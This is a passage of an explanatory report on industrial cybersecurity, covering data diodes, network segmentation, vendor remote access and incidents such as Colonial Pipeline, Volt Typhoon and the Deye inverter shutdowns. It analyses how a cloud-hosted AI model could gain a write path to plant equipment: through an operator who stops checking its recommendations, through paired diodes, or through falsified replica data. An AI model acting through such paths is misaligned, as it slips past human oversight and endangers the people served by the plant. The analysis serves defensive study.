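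In *Cross domain approach and architecture*, published in May 2026, Britain's NCSC now describes cross domain as a way to understand and reduce the risks in an organization's data flows, rather than as a product. The guidance rejects the idea that a single box between two networks can eliminate risk. It also covers two-way services, including those that software calls over the internet, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

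A plant could use such controls to let a cloud-hosted model send a pump speed between 900 and 1,500 revolutions per minute and nothing else. The model would then have a write path, with limits enforced on site.

### A model behind a diode

Suppose a waterworks has three large pumps, and its only outside connection is a gateway that only sends data out. The historian records each pump's speed, vibration, bearing temperature and flow every ten seconds. The gateway copies these values to a replica of the historian in the office, which uploads them over the internet to a cloud-hosted model.

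Over six days, the vibration of pump 2 rises from 2.8 to 4.9 millimeters per second and its bearing warms by 12 degrees, while the flow stays the same. The model attributes this to a worn bearing and recommends running the pump at 1,200 revolutions per minute instead of 1,450 until someone replaces the part.

The model receives only the data the owner chose to copy, after a slight delay, and cannot request more data from the plant. A detailed vibration recording might show whether the bearing is worn or the shaft is out of line, but someone at the plant would have to add it to the export. The model also cannot slow the pump for a minute to test its diagnosis. If the readings stop, it cannot query the sensor to find out whether the pump, the gateway or the network has failed.

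Suppose that the model, or an intruder using it, tries to change the speed directly. It breaks into the gateway's office-side computer and writes a valid command for the pump's controller. The command cannot travel down the fiber because the office end has no transmitter. The intruder could still falsify the replica so that office staff think a healthy pump is failing and ask the control room to stop it. The control room's own screens would still show the true readings.

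The genuine recommendation reaches the plant through people. A maintenance engineer reads it on her office computer and phones the control room, where the operator checks the bearing temperature and enters the new speed, 1,200. Within seconds, that value crosses the gateway, and the model can detect whether the vibration falls. The model and the two employees form a control loop, though each adjustment takes minutes or hours.

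The same feedback would be useful to an attacker who had got malicious code into the plant on a USB stick. An outside model with access to the replica could monitor the code's effect on the pumps, which it could not do at an air-gapped site. The code might also hide messages in the exported readings, but the model still could not send corrections to the code.

### When the operator always agrees

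Suppose the waterworks has received 300 recommendations in a year, and the operator has typed in every one but stopped checking them months ago. The gateway still blocks every incoming signal, but because the operator reliably enters the model's recommendations, the model in effect has a write path to any setting he can enter. If it recommended 1,600 revolutions per minute and the controller accepted that value, the pump would run at that speed.

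An operator who relays the model's recommendations to the controller is a much narrower path than a network connection. He can type in perhaps a few dozen changes an hour, and his screen lets him change set points and start equipment but not edit the controller's program. A recommendation he reads on a screen or hears over the phone cannot exploit a flaw in the controller's software, as a malformed packet might. He may also object to an outrageous recommendation, such as stopping all three pumps during a heat wave, even after a year of agreeing to everything. Most of these protections disappear if he loads a settings file from the model without reading it.

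NCSC says that monitoring and analytics systems should observe and analyze, with no direct control over equipment. The waterworks follows this advice, but its model still effectively sets the pump speeds through recommendations that the operator approves. The owner could test how carefully the operator checks them by occasionally inserting a wrong one. Limits programmed into the controller are more dependable than the operator's approval because they do not require his attention.

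### Two diodes facing opposite ways

Some owners who want both the assurance of a diode and a two-way service install one diode pointing out and another pointing in, with software on the plant side that processes incoming requests and matches them with outgoing answers. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern", an engineer's term for a common solution that does not work, in its January 2026 guidance. It says a diode "solely ensures data directionality". A pair of diodes lets data through in both directions, so the security depends on the software.

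Andrew Ginter agrees in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* and compares the arrangement to the loops through which attackers control malware. Ginter works for Waterfall, which makes unidirectional gateways, and accuses some diode vendors of making claims they cannot defend. NCSC is also wary of a single inward diode followed by software meant to make the data safe, because that software may itself have flaws when it reads hostile data. It would expect hardware to check the data's structure first for such a design to count as cross-domain.

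The makers do defend pairs of independent one-way streams. Nexor's *Diodes are Diodes and Guards are Guards* gives the example of a remote camera that sends video out through one diode and receives pan, tilt and zoom instructions through another. Ginter writes that he increasingly sees inward one-way links at customers' sites, but never with a single protocol split between an inward link and an outward one.

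Keeping the streams independent makes an attack harder, because no program in the plant answers requests from outside, but it does not prevent a cloud-hosted model from taking control. In Nexor's example, the person who watches the video also steers the camera, so the streams form a loop outside the protected network. A model could likewise read vibration data through an outward diode and send pump speeds through an inward one. Any inward link whose contents can change a setting is a write path, even if it uses one-way hardware.

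An owner who wants such a link can still restrict what it accepts. Ginter imagines a cloud-based AI that sends encrypted commands straight to a plant's PLCs, and doubts that a firewall could tell whether they were safe. He would rather have the AI send a short file to the plant's production management system, with a drum's target temperature given as a point in its permitted range, such as 73 percent, instead of as 352 °C. A simple check of the file's format, including that the value is between 0 and 100 percent, is then enough to keep the temperature within that range. A bad value could still spoil a batch. Ginter concedes that most owners have to use whatever protocols their vendors offer.

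### Updates, repairs and price

An outward diode also keeps out things the plant needs. Software patches and new production recipes have to come in by hand, with the risks Byres described, or through a separate inward channel. A turbine manufacturer can monitor its machine through a diode but cannot log in to repair it. Services that need two-way communication, such as checking an operator's password against an office directory, do not work across it.

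Manufacturers sell additional equipment for these cases. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* describes Secure Bypass, a time-limited switch that controls how often and how long a plant's software is exposed to outside networks. Waterfall also sells a remote-access product with a hardware filter that admits only its own protocol. Both can be sensible, but a plant with a gateway may therefore also have an inward path, open either for an hour a month or permanently.

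Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, according to Story and den Besten. The parts for their own diode cost less than a thousandth of that, so most of the commercial price presumably pays for software, certification and support. Commercial products do not work with one another, and their makers publish no figures on reliability. A water utility with 60 pumping stations would pay $6 million to put a $100,000 diode at every station. It could instead install a single gateway at its control center, but the links from there to the stations would still run both ways.

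Makers say diodes are easier to use than their reputation suggests. Owl Cyber Defense's *7 Myths About Data Diodes* states that customers install more than 95 percent of the company's diodes themselves within a few hours, and that the devices need no patches. The company concedes that unidirectional gateways may take weeks or months to install.

Attackers can also go around a diode. In a 2022 draft revision of its *Regulatory Guide 5.71*, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, said that a diode alone would not meet its requirement for layered defenses. An attacker might tamper with equipment before delivery, infect a USB stick or laptop, use a wireless connection, or enter the plant in person. Of these, only a wireless connection would give a remote AI model live access.

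### Who uses them

Nuclear plants are the best-known industrial users of data diodes. Every US power reactor must have an NRC-approved cybersecurity plan, which owners typically base on *Regulatory Guide 5.71* or an industry template (NRC OIG, 2026). A diode can satisfy the guide's layered design, which is one accepted way to comply but is not binding.

In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed revising these rules to reduce the regulatory burden on plants. A draft guide released the same month for an alternative set of rules, open to newer reactor designs, says that plants may use data diodes to limit the boundary of a secure zone. But NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) also allows remote monitoring, access and even control if the owner shows that attackers could not use the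 connection, and it calls for additional analysis of remote operation and AI. A reactor that relied on remote control could not have an outward diode as its only link.

Elsewhere, the incentives are weaker. In its presentation *Unleash Data and Physically Block Cyberattacks*, the diode maker Fend cites US Defense Department criteria from October 2023 that recommend diodes for the control systems of military facilities, and markets diodes to industrial companies as a safe way to use cloud-based AI. OPSWAT, another maker, argues in *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* that diodes reduce electric utilities' paperwork under NERC CIP, North America's mandatory grid security standards, partly because there are no firewall changes to document. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, recommends a gateway or diode for industrial sites, according to Avnet's *Data security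 in the IIoT is only going one way*.

The best available figure on adoption comes from *The (CS)2AI-KPMG Control System Cybersecurity Annual Report 2024*, by an association of industrial security professionals and the consultancy KPMG. Among organizations that own or operate control systems, 29 percent said they used unidirectional gateways or diodes, and 65 percent said they used firewalls. The report attributes the low use of diodes to their reputation for complexity and cost, and predicts that use will grow as both decline.

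The true share is probably lower than 29 percent. The respondents chose to take part and mostly work in the field, and Waterfall was one of the survey's sponsors. Story and den Besten describe diodes as mostly confined to nuclear plants and government networks that handle classified information, which is hard to reconcile with almost a third of operators using them. An organization with 40 sites can also answer yes if only one of them has a diode.

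### Premise 2

The second premise is true of a link that runs through an outward-facing diode, and no cloud-hosted model, however capable, can send a command over such a link. But the premise is not true of every path out of a plant. Firewalls are more than twice as common as diodes in the survey, and an ordinary firewall lets replies back in even when it allows only outbound connections.

The "nearly all" version also fails. A site meets the premise only if every one of its links is one-way. Ginter describes plants that run a gateway alongside a firewall and switch off the firewall in an emergency, while the gateway continues to send readings out. The rest of the time, these plants have a two-way connection. The 29 percent therefore includes some plants that do not meet the premise, and much of the remaining 71 percent presumably relies on firewalls, since few sites have a real air gap.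 At plants that rely on firewalls, whether a model's commands get through depends on the firewall's rules and on how the owner has divided the network behind it.

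## Segmented networks and how joining office and plant systems has weakened them

Plants that keep a two-way connection usually rely on segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them. Good segmentation gives an office computer or a cloud-hosted model a narrow route to plant data and no route to equipment such as pumps. A path to the internet remains, so the plant's safety depends on whether the barriers along it work as the owner believes.

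### Zones, conduits and firewalls

The usual terms for describing segmented networks come from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control system security. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. A waterworks might have one zone for its office, one for the control center and one for each pumping station. The owner assesses what could happen if someone took over the equipment in a zone, then sets a target security level for that zone from 1 to 4. Level 1 guards against accidents and casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

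Zones need not follow the levels of the Purdue model. A chlorine-dosing controller and a pump controller both belong to level 1, but a wrong chlorine dose could poison people, so the owner may put the chlorine controller in its own zone.

A conduit normally runs through a firewall. Each firewall rule names a source, a destination and a port, which is a number that identifies a service on the receiving computer. A careful owner lists the traffic the plant needs and blocks everything else. NCSC treats simple lists of this kind, installed on routers and switches, as the minimum between zones.

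Some firewalls also inspect the commands inside packets, a technique called deep packet inspection. Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, numbers its commands. Command 3 reads a stored value from a controller, and command 6 writes a new one. A firewall that can parse Modbus can allow command 3 and block command 6, so that the connection can be used to read values but not to change them. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, so an intruder who takes over the firewall can read and alter everything that passes through it.

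Many owners separate zones with virtual local area networks (VLANs), which make one physical switch behave like several. They cost little because they need no new cable, but a single wrong setting can rejoin two zones.

### One request for a week of pump data

Connections from the office and plant networks end in the DMZ, a buffer network between the two. A careful owner keeps a copy of the plant's historian there for office software to query.

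Suppose a planner wants last week's flow through pump 2. She logs in to the historian copy with a password and a code from her phone, and her computer sends the request over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use. The firewall between the office and the DMZ lets the request through because a rule allows planning computers to reach this one server on this one port. The server checks that her account may read flow data and returns 1,008 values, one for every ten minutes of the week. The firewall lets the reply through because it belongs to the connection she opened.

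Her request never enters the control network. The plant's own historian has already sent the values to the DMZ over a separate link. In NCSC's design, that link carries data only outward.

| Attempt from the planner's computer | Result |
|---|---|
| Read pump flow from the copy in the DMZ | Allowed |
| Change a value in the copy | The server refuses, because her account can only read |
| Query the original historian | The office-side firewall has no rule for that destination and blocks it |
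| Send a new speed to the pump's controller | Blocked, because industrial protocols may not leave the control network |
| Take over the copy and connect from there to the plant | The plant-side barrier blocks new inbound connections |

A cloud-hosted model with the planner's account would have the same access. It could receive data and advise someone, but it would have no write path.

The design works only as long as nobody adds exceptions. An engineer who has to work from home one weekend may ask for a firewall rule that lets her laptop reach the control server directly. If nobody deletes the rule afterward, a route around the DMZ stays open, though the drawings don't show it.

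### Smaller zones inside the plant

An intruder who gets past the boundary of a flat network can reach every device on it. Micro-segmentation divides zones further, sometimes down to a single device or protocol. In NCSC's example, a sensor is allowed to communicate with its own controller but nothing else in the zone. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) extends this to individual data points, with separate permissions to read or write each value in a controller.

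At the waterworks, the control server could then set the pump's speed but not the chlorine dose, and the historian could only read them. Someone who took over the historian would learn a lot about the plant but couldn't change it. Someone who took over the control server could still set a harmful pump speed, because the rules have to let the server control the pump. Limits inside the controller would have to block harmful speeds.

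Finer rules take more work because engineers must find out which devices communicate with each other, including rare exchanges during a startup or an emergency. A rule that blocks a necessary message they overlooked can stop the process.

### The eight British principles

NCSC and its partners organized their January 2026 guidance around eight principles, which they present as goals rather than minimum requirements.

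| Principle | Main advice |
|---|---|
| 1. Balance risks and opportunities | Write a business case for every connection and name a senior owner of the risk |
| 2. Limit exposure | Open connections from inside the plant, and only when someone needs them |
| 3. Centralize and standardize connections | Replace one-off links with a few shared, well-maintained routes |
| 4. Use standard, secure protocols | Authenticate messages and check that data has the expected form and range |
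| 5. Harden the boundary | Use devices that staff can update and replace, with no default passwords |
| 6. Limit the impact of a break-in | Divide the network, and give monitoring systems no power to control equipment |
| 7. Log and monitor connections | Learn what normal traffic looks like and investigate departures from it |
| 8. Plan for isolation | Design and test ways to disconnect |

The emphasis is on the boundary because the equipment behind it is old. A utility can replace a firewall without stopping its pumps, but it may have to wait years to replace a controller. NCSC tells owners to treat obsolete products as untrusted, and to regard segmentation around them as a temporary measure with a date for replacement. Since control equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, that measure could stay in place for a long time.

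The first principle is that owners should consider whether a new connection will make the plant depend on an outside service. An owner who connects a cloud-hosted model to save electricity might find two years later that nobody on site remembers how to schedule the pumps. Disconnecting would then be much harder, even though the firewall rules had not changed.

### The American guide to zero trust

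CISA published its guide in April 2026 with the FBI and the departments of War, Energy and State. Under zero trust, the owner checks each user and device every time they request access, even if they are on the right network, and designs the network on the assumption that an intruder is already inside.

Office security teams developed the idea, and the agencies say applying it wholesale to plants is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many controllers cannot check who is sending a command. An operator in an emergency can't wait for a failed login server, so the guide requires emergency accounts that bypass the normal checks and leave a record. It generally recommends digital signatures over encryption inside the plant, partly because operations can continue after a certificate expires if the messages are still readable.

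The guide calls segmentation one of the most effective controls for OT, but says it is "not foolproof". It tells buyers to avoid products whose security depends entirely on an air gap or a segmented network.

Its most useful advice on joined networks is to give the plant its own login directory, with no trust relationship between it and the office's. Many companies manage logins with Microsoft's Active Directory, and some use one directory for both the office and the plant. An intruder who steals an administrator's login in the office may then be able to use it in the control room. Firewalls don't help much against this because their rules have to let administrators through.

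*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compromise of credentials shared between IT and OT tied with ransomware as the most common type of incident in the 2026 SANS survey, at 31 percent each.

### Why companies joined the two networks

Companies had good reasons to connect their plants. Linking a gas or water company's meters to its billing system saves someone from copying the readings. Predictive maintenance, which looks for signs of wear in vibration and temperature readings, needs a continuous supply of data. Remote monitoring lets one control room supervise dozens of sites that once had their own crews. Once those crews are gone, the company depends on the connection, because nobody is left at the site to do the work without it.

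Older control networks often used serial cables and manufacturers' own protocols, so an office computer could not connect to them without special hardware. From the 1990s, manufacturers moved to Ethernet and the internet protocols, partly because the components were cheap. Modbus, designed in 1979 for serial lines, gained a version that runs over ordinary networks but still has no password. Operator screens and control servers moved to Windows, so much of the control room now shared the flaws of office computers and could be attacked with the same tools.

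More recently, plants have put several servers on one physical machine using a hypervisor, software that runs many virtual computers. The control server, historian and engineering software may all depend on the same hypervisor. An attacker who disables it also disables the operators' screens, without sending a command to any controller.

Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that industrial disruption in 2025 often came through hypervisors and supporting servers. Dragos counts 3,300 industrial organizations that ransomware groups hit that year in *Launched*, the announcement of its 2026 annual report. That total includes attacks confined to office computers. Dragos also argues that companies mislabel many plant incidents as IT incidents because the affected machine was a Windows server, even when the server ran the control software.

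### How many controllers are on the open internet?

Some control equipment has no barrier between it and the internet. Scanning companies find it by sending a short message to nearly every ordinary internet address, on the ports that industrial protocols use, and counting the replies that appear to come from such equipment. Anyone, including attackers, can search some of the resulting databases.

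Counts of industrial systems exposed to the internet differ enormously. Censys, a scanning company, found about 145,000 exposed industrial control services worldwide in 2024, roughly a third of them in the United States. Bitsight, which rates companies' security, reported in 2025 that the number of addresses with exposed equipment each month had risen from about 160,000 to 180,000 during 2024. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026*, written with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, puts the number of "OT-related devices" visible on the public internet at nearly 20 million, after a 332 percent increase in exposed devices and services.

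A gap of more than a hundredfold must come mainly from different definitions. "OT-related" presumably covers much more than controllers, including networking equipment and building systems. A more than fourfold rise in exposure is also hard to reconcile with Bitsight's figure of about 12 percent growth in a year. The smaller counts are much more useful for judging whether someone could send a command to a machine. Palo Alto Networks sells firewalls to the owners of these devices.

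Even the smaller counts include systems that control nothing important. Security researchers set up decoys (honeypots) that imitate controllers to attract attackers. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, in *All that Glitters is not Gold* (2025), estimated that 15 to 25 percent of the apparent control systems in Censys' data were decoys. Removing that share from 145,000 services would leave about 109,000 to 123,000. Some of those belong to heating systems in office buildings, electricity meters or training equipment. A device whose address changes during the month may be counted twice, and a reply does not prove that the device would accept a command.

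The scans also miss controllers on unusual ports. A scan for industrial protocols will overlook an operator's screen that is available through ordinary remote-desktop software, even though whoever logs in could control the whole plant. The largest group they miss is equipment behind a badly segmented office network, which an office worker's computer can reach but no outside scan can detect.

### Segmentation problems found on site

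In *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*, Dragos says that 81 percent of its service reports described poor segmentation between IT and OT, and 53 percent described internet-facing systems. The reports come from assessments, penetration tests and similar work that clients paid for in 2025.

Dragos' clients are not typical plants, and it is unclear whether this makes the figures too high or too low. A company that hires specialists probably cares more about security than most, but it may also have hired them because it had just suffered a break-in or suspected a weakness. A finding of poor segmentation also does not mean that an intruder could get from the office network to the plant's control systems. One overly broad firewall rule might be enough for a consultant to report it, and Dragos sells products that help with the problem. Still, 81 percent is far too high to be explained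 by a few careless owners.

In the SANS survey of practitioners, the share of organizations that reported an incident in their control systems rose from 22 percent in 2025 to 34 percent in 2026, the largest jump the survey has recorded. Part of the increase may come from a change in who answered, because the number of respondents more than doubled, from 330 to 696. SANS also does not inspect sites, so the survey misses incidents that practitioners did not notice. Only 13 percent said they could fully follow an attack across both IT and OT.

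*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that 20 percent of survey respondents had full detection coverage at level 3 of the Purdue model, where the historians are, and 10 percent at level 2, where the control servers and operator screens are. An owner who can't see traffic at those levels can't easily check that the segmentation works.

### Colonial Pipeline

In 2021, criminals entered Colonial Pipeline's systems through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, then encrypted some of the company's office computers. The pipeline carried about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, told the Senate that staff shut it down within about an hour of finding the ransom note.

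Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and drivers in several states queued for gasoline. In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, alleging that the company's failure to plan properly for a manual shutdown and restart had contributed to the disruption.

The barrier between the office and plant networks may well have held, or the attackers may never have tested it. Either way, the person in the control room that morning could not tell how far the intruders had got. Segmentation limits the disruption from an office attack only if the owner can quickly become confident enough in it to keep the plant running.

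The case also shows a limit of the isolation argument. The criminals never had a write path to a valve or pump, but people responded to their attack by stopping the flow for days. An intruder in a plant's office systems could therefore cause a shutdown even if all four premises held for the plant's control equipment.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, though China denies involvement. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organizations. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis, since the targets had little value for ordinary espionage.

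One victim was a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Intruders stayed in its network for more than 300 days before the utility learned of them in late 2023. According to Dragos, which helped with the response, the intruders took information about how the utility operated its equipment and laid out its grid. No outage was reported.

Volt Typhoon could stay so long because it used valid accounts and software already on the computers, which made its activity look like routine administration. CISA uses the group as an example of the danger of shared accounts, which give an intruder in the office one way into the plant.

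Dragos (2026) reports that VOLTZITE, a group it connects with Volt Typhoon, manipulated engineering workstations to extract configuration files and alarm data and find out what makes a process stop. Engineers use these computers to program controllers, so the group not only received data without authorization but was also very close to direct command. It evidently had a path from outside to the workstations, regardless of what the network drawings showed.

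### Campaigns against exposed controllers

Attackers need much less patience when a controller is connected directly to the internet. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a booster station of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched the station to manual operation, and the drinking water remained safe. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices of the same make, 34 of them in the US water sector. The devices were reachable from the internet, and many still had the manufacturer's default password or no password.

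In April 2025 intruders fully opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, for about four hours. Nobody was hurt, because the river could carry far more than the extra water. The control panel was accessible over the internet, and the owner suspected a weak password. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. The intruders commanded the equipment directly, which is the highest grade of reach, and they did not go through an office network to do it.

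On August 19, 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers searched internet scanning platforms for exposed devices and disguised the scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies called it "an active threat", though the activity they described was reconnaissance and preparation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) lists manufacturing, energy, water, and food and agriculture among the sectors at risk.

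In this campaign, people apparently ran code that a model had helped write, so the model itself may not have connected to a controller. But a controller that accepts connections from any computer on the internet would also accept them from one operated by a cloud-hosted model. Network separation does not protect these devices, whether a person or a model is connecting.

All three campaigns depended on exposure that the owners could have removed. NCSC advises owners to search for their own equipment with the same scanning tools that attackers use, and to investigate anything they find. This is probably the cheapest improvement a small utility can make, since it needs no new controllers. But a utility may not know which internet addresses to check if a contractor installed the modem and the contract is in the contractor's name.

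### Does good segmentation limit the damage?

Defenders of segmentation reply that these cases show what happens without it. A controller on the open internet is not segmented, and neither is a plant that shares its logins with the office. Defenders can cite SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*, which states that attackers moved quickly through flat networks, while the same intrusions in well-designed networks were "slower, louder, and easier to manage". It attributes the difference to structure rather than to tools or staffing.

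This is plausible, because each barrier forces an intruder to take another step that staff might notice. But the article gives no numbers, and the effect of segmentation is hard to separate from the effects of other precautions. A company that has divided its network well probably also has more engineers, better logs and a response plan that its staff have read.

In the 2025 SANS survey, sites under mandatory security rules had about as many incidents as other sites, but roughly 50 percent fewer financial losses and safety impacts. We would expect this if the rules did little to keep intruders out but a lot to contain them. Regulated sites were also more likely to have segmented remote access.

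About 73 of the 330 respondents had suffered an incident, and 8 percent of the incidents, or around six, posed a risk to safety. That is too few to draw much of a conclusion from the comparison between regulated and unregulated sites. Regulation also requires training, testing and record-keeping, any of which might explain part of a real difference.

Better evidence may come from the decisions that segmentation makes possible. CISA says an owner may have to shut down at once if intruders reach the network of a plant's safety systems, but can reasonably keep operating if they reach only an engineering workstation that is disconnected from the plant. An owner with a flat network has to treat every break-in as if it had reached the safety systems. Colonial's staff faced much the same problem, whether or not their network was well divided.

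Segmentation therefore seems to limit damage, though nobody has measured by how much. The reported cases make it look less effective than it is, because a break-in that ends at the DMZ rarely becomes news and may never appear in an incident survey.

### Direct and indirect paths

The exposed controllers are further counterexamples to the first premise, because strangers can connect to them over the internet. There are probably more than 100,000 such devices and services, excluding decoys, although many control nothing important. They are likely a small fraction of the world's control equipment, so the narrower claim that nearly all controllers have no direct, unguarded internet connection is probably right.

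The premise, however, rules out any network path, including indirect ones, which are the most common. They run from the internet to an office computer, then to a server in the DMZ or a shared directory, and on to the control room. A good DMZ can make such a path useless for sending commands. Dragos' findings suggest that many plants have weaker barriers, and Volt Typhoon's long stays show that owners may not notice an intruder. Even at well-segmented plants, owners deliberately leave openings for the manufacturers and contractors who maintain the equipment.

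## Remote access by vendors and manufacturers

Few plants could cut off these connections for long. Zorz reports that 58 percent of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey expected to be down within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, while 10 percent thought they could run indefinitely. Under the third premise of the isolation argument, two-way connections like these may exist, but rules or people keep AI from sending commands over them. Vendor access is a hard test of this premise because the computer at the far end belongs to another company, and the plant's owner may not know who or what is using it.

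### From the vendor's computer to the controller

Suppose pump 2 at the waterworks keeps tripping when it starts, and a support engineer at the pump's manufacturer offers to look at it. She connects from her laptop, over the internet, to the utility's remote-access gateway and opens a session on an engineering workstation in the control network. The workstation connects to the pump's controller. Until someone closes the session an hour later, she can do anything the workstation can do, including commanding the pump directly and replacing the controller's program.

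A permanent monitoring link is officially only for receiving data and giving advice. The maker of a gas turbine might install a small computer beside it that collects temperature and vibration readings and sends them continuously to a monitoring center through an encrypted tunnel. Analysts there phone the plant when a bearing looks worn. But such a tunnel normally carries traffic both ways, and the manufacturer may also use it for repairs. If the small computer can write to the turbine's controller, the manufacturer can command the turbine directly, even if nobody has done so for years.

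Some equipment takes commands from its manufacturer's cloud every day. A home battery connects through the household's router to the manufacturer's servers and keeps the connection open. The servers can send back a new charging schedule, a command to switch off, or new firmware (the built-in software that runs the device), without approval from anyone in the house. The firmware may reject dangerous settings on site, but the manufacturer can remove that limit by replacing the firmware over the same connection, so this is still direct command.

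### Brokered and just-in-time access

NCSC recommends a brokered connection for outside support. The outside engineer connects to a broker in the DMZ, and the broker checks her identity and relays her session to the equipment over a second connection. In a common version, the broker passes on only her keystrokes and mouse movements and sends back a picture of the screen. Her laptop never joins the control network, and the equipment is never directly exposed to the internet.

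With just-in-time access, the utility enables the connection used by the manufacturer's technician for an agreed job and disables it afterward. If the manufacturer needs 20 two-hour sessions a year, the connection is enabled for 40 of the year's 8,760 hours, or less than half a percent of the time. While it is disabled, an intruder who has stolen the technician's password cannot use it to get in this way.

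Neither measure restricts what the remote user does once connected. A utility employee can watch the session and cut it off, but a broker that relays keystrokes can't check whether a pump speed is safe. The broker is also an attractive target because it has a route into the plant. NCSC advises owners to keep the broker updated and to use modern authentication on it.

NCSC considers old devices unsuitable for direct outside connections and suggests placing a newer component in front of them. This could be a gateway that translates and inspects the traffic, or a jump host, which is a hardened computer that the vendor's staff have to work from.

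These methods were designed for occasional sessions. A home battery exchanges data with its manufacturer's servers around the clock, so there is no separate session for anyone to approve, and the household has no control room.

### How common vendor access is

The most detailed count comes from Claroty, which sells remote-access products for industrial sites. Its *55% of OT Environments Contain Four or More Remote Access Tools* (2024) draws on data from more than 50,000 devices with remote access. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a third of the sites had six or more tools, and that four in five had more than two that were not built for enterprise use. Such tools lack features such as session recording and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Claroty's *The Problem with Remote Access Tool Sprawl* mentions 16 or more tools in some cases.

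These are counts of tools rather than vendors, and an owner's staff use some of them. But several suppliers each bringing their own software would produce a similar pattern. Each additional tool is another product to update and another set of accounts to close.

Newer surveys suggest that control over these connections is weak. In the 2025 SANS survey, at most 13 percent of respondents had fully implemented session recording or live approval of sessions, according to Christopher. About 31 percent had no central inventory of their remote access points, so they could not be sure of closing them all in an emergency. Sixty percent said a lack of time, money or staff stood in the way of better controls, and 46 percent cited old systems. SANS traces much of the exposure to 2020, when companies hurriedly opened remote access during the pandemic and often never tightened it.

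Half of the small sample of incidents in that survey involved unauthorized access from outside. That share includes intruders who used the company's own remote-access accounts or found an exposed controller, so it does not measure vendor access alone, although people sometimes cite it that way. The 2026 survey's leading incident categories do not show how many intruders came in through a vendor either.

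Some owners are also slow to revoke a vendor's access after a job, so the access is not truly just-in-time. Tosi, another seller of remote-access products, found that one in three US organizations takes hours or longer to revoke it, and one in eight takes days or weeks (announced in *The Weakest Link in OT Security*, Manchester Times).

### Solar inverters and batteries

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it to the alternating current the grid uses. The inverter also controls how much power flows out and how the system responds when the grid's voltage or frequency drifts. Most modern inverters can connect to a manufacturer's cloud, which lets owners see their panels' output in an app and lets the manufacturer diagnose faults and send updates. This connection is probably the most widespread route for making changes to power equipment over the internet.

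The Chinese manufacturer Deye found flaws in the Wi-Fi firmware of its microinverters, small units that serve one or a few solar panels. In a security notice, it told owners that their installer or Deye's own support team could install the corrected firmware remotely. This is a sensible way to fix a security flaw in a device on a roof, but the same route could also deliver firmware that switches the device off.

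Intruders might also use this remote access. In pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026), a security researcher describes breaking into microinverters made by AP Systems, and estimates that this took one hour with AI and would have taken about three days without it. An intruder could damage the devices with altered firmware or shut down many of them at once. The researcher reported the flaw to the manufacturer in November 2025.

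### The Deye shutdowns of November 2024

In mid-November 2024, some Deye inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message telling their owners to contact a dealer. The blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reproduces a message saying that the device was not permitted in those three countries and mentions reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. A reader in Costa Rica commented that his house had no power or running water for 16 days, until Deye sent him an unlock code.

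The background was apparently commercial. Deye makes inverters for the American company Sol-Ark, which, according to the same post, had held exclusive US sales rights since 2018. Other dealers had been importing Deye-branded inverters. In a joint statement about unauthorized shutdowns, the rival suppliers EG4 Electronics (2024) and Luxpowertek noted that the on-screen messages mentioned exclusivity agreements.

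Deye denied controlling the devices remotely. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, the company said that only a few inverters, all in the United States, displayed the message, and that an authorization check built into each device triggered the message automatically. Deye said the check was for safety, because the inverters lacked the certification that US rules require. Sol-Ark replied that it had no control over Deye's actions and that the affected inverters were not its brand. It offered the owners replacements at a reduced price.

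Deye's account differs less than it seems to from the blog's, in which Deye sent a shutdown signal over the internet. A check that runs entirely inside the inverter needs a date or location rule that Deye programmed in advance, whereas one that consults Deye's servers lets Deye disable the inverter at any time. The blog's author infers from Sol-Ark's statement that offline inverters kept working, which would suggest that the check used the servers, but nobody has published a technical analysis. Either way, Deye's software stopped equipment that customers had bought and installed, and no operator could object beforehand.

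### How much power a few manufacturers could switch

Grid operators worry about thousands of inverters switching at the same moment. Continental Europe's grid holds enough reserve to withstand the sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts, the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. In a 2025 study for SolarPower Europe, the industry's trade association, the consultancy DNV found that more than a dozen manufacturers, including Western ones, each controlled well over 3 gigawatts of installed inverters. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents European makers, estimated that the Chinese companies Huawei and Sungrow could remotely control 168 gigawatts.

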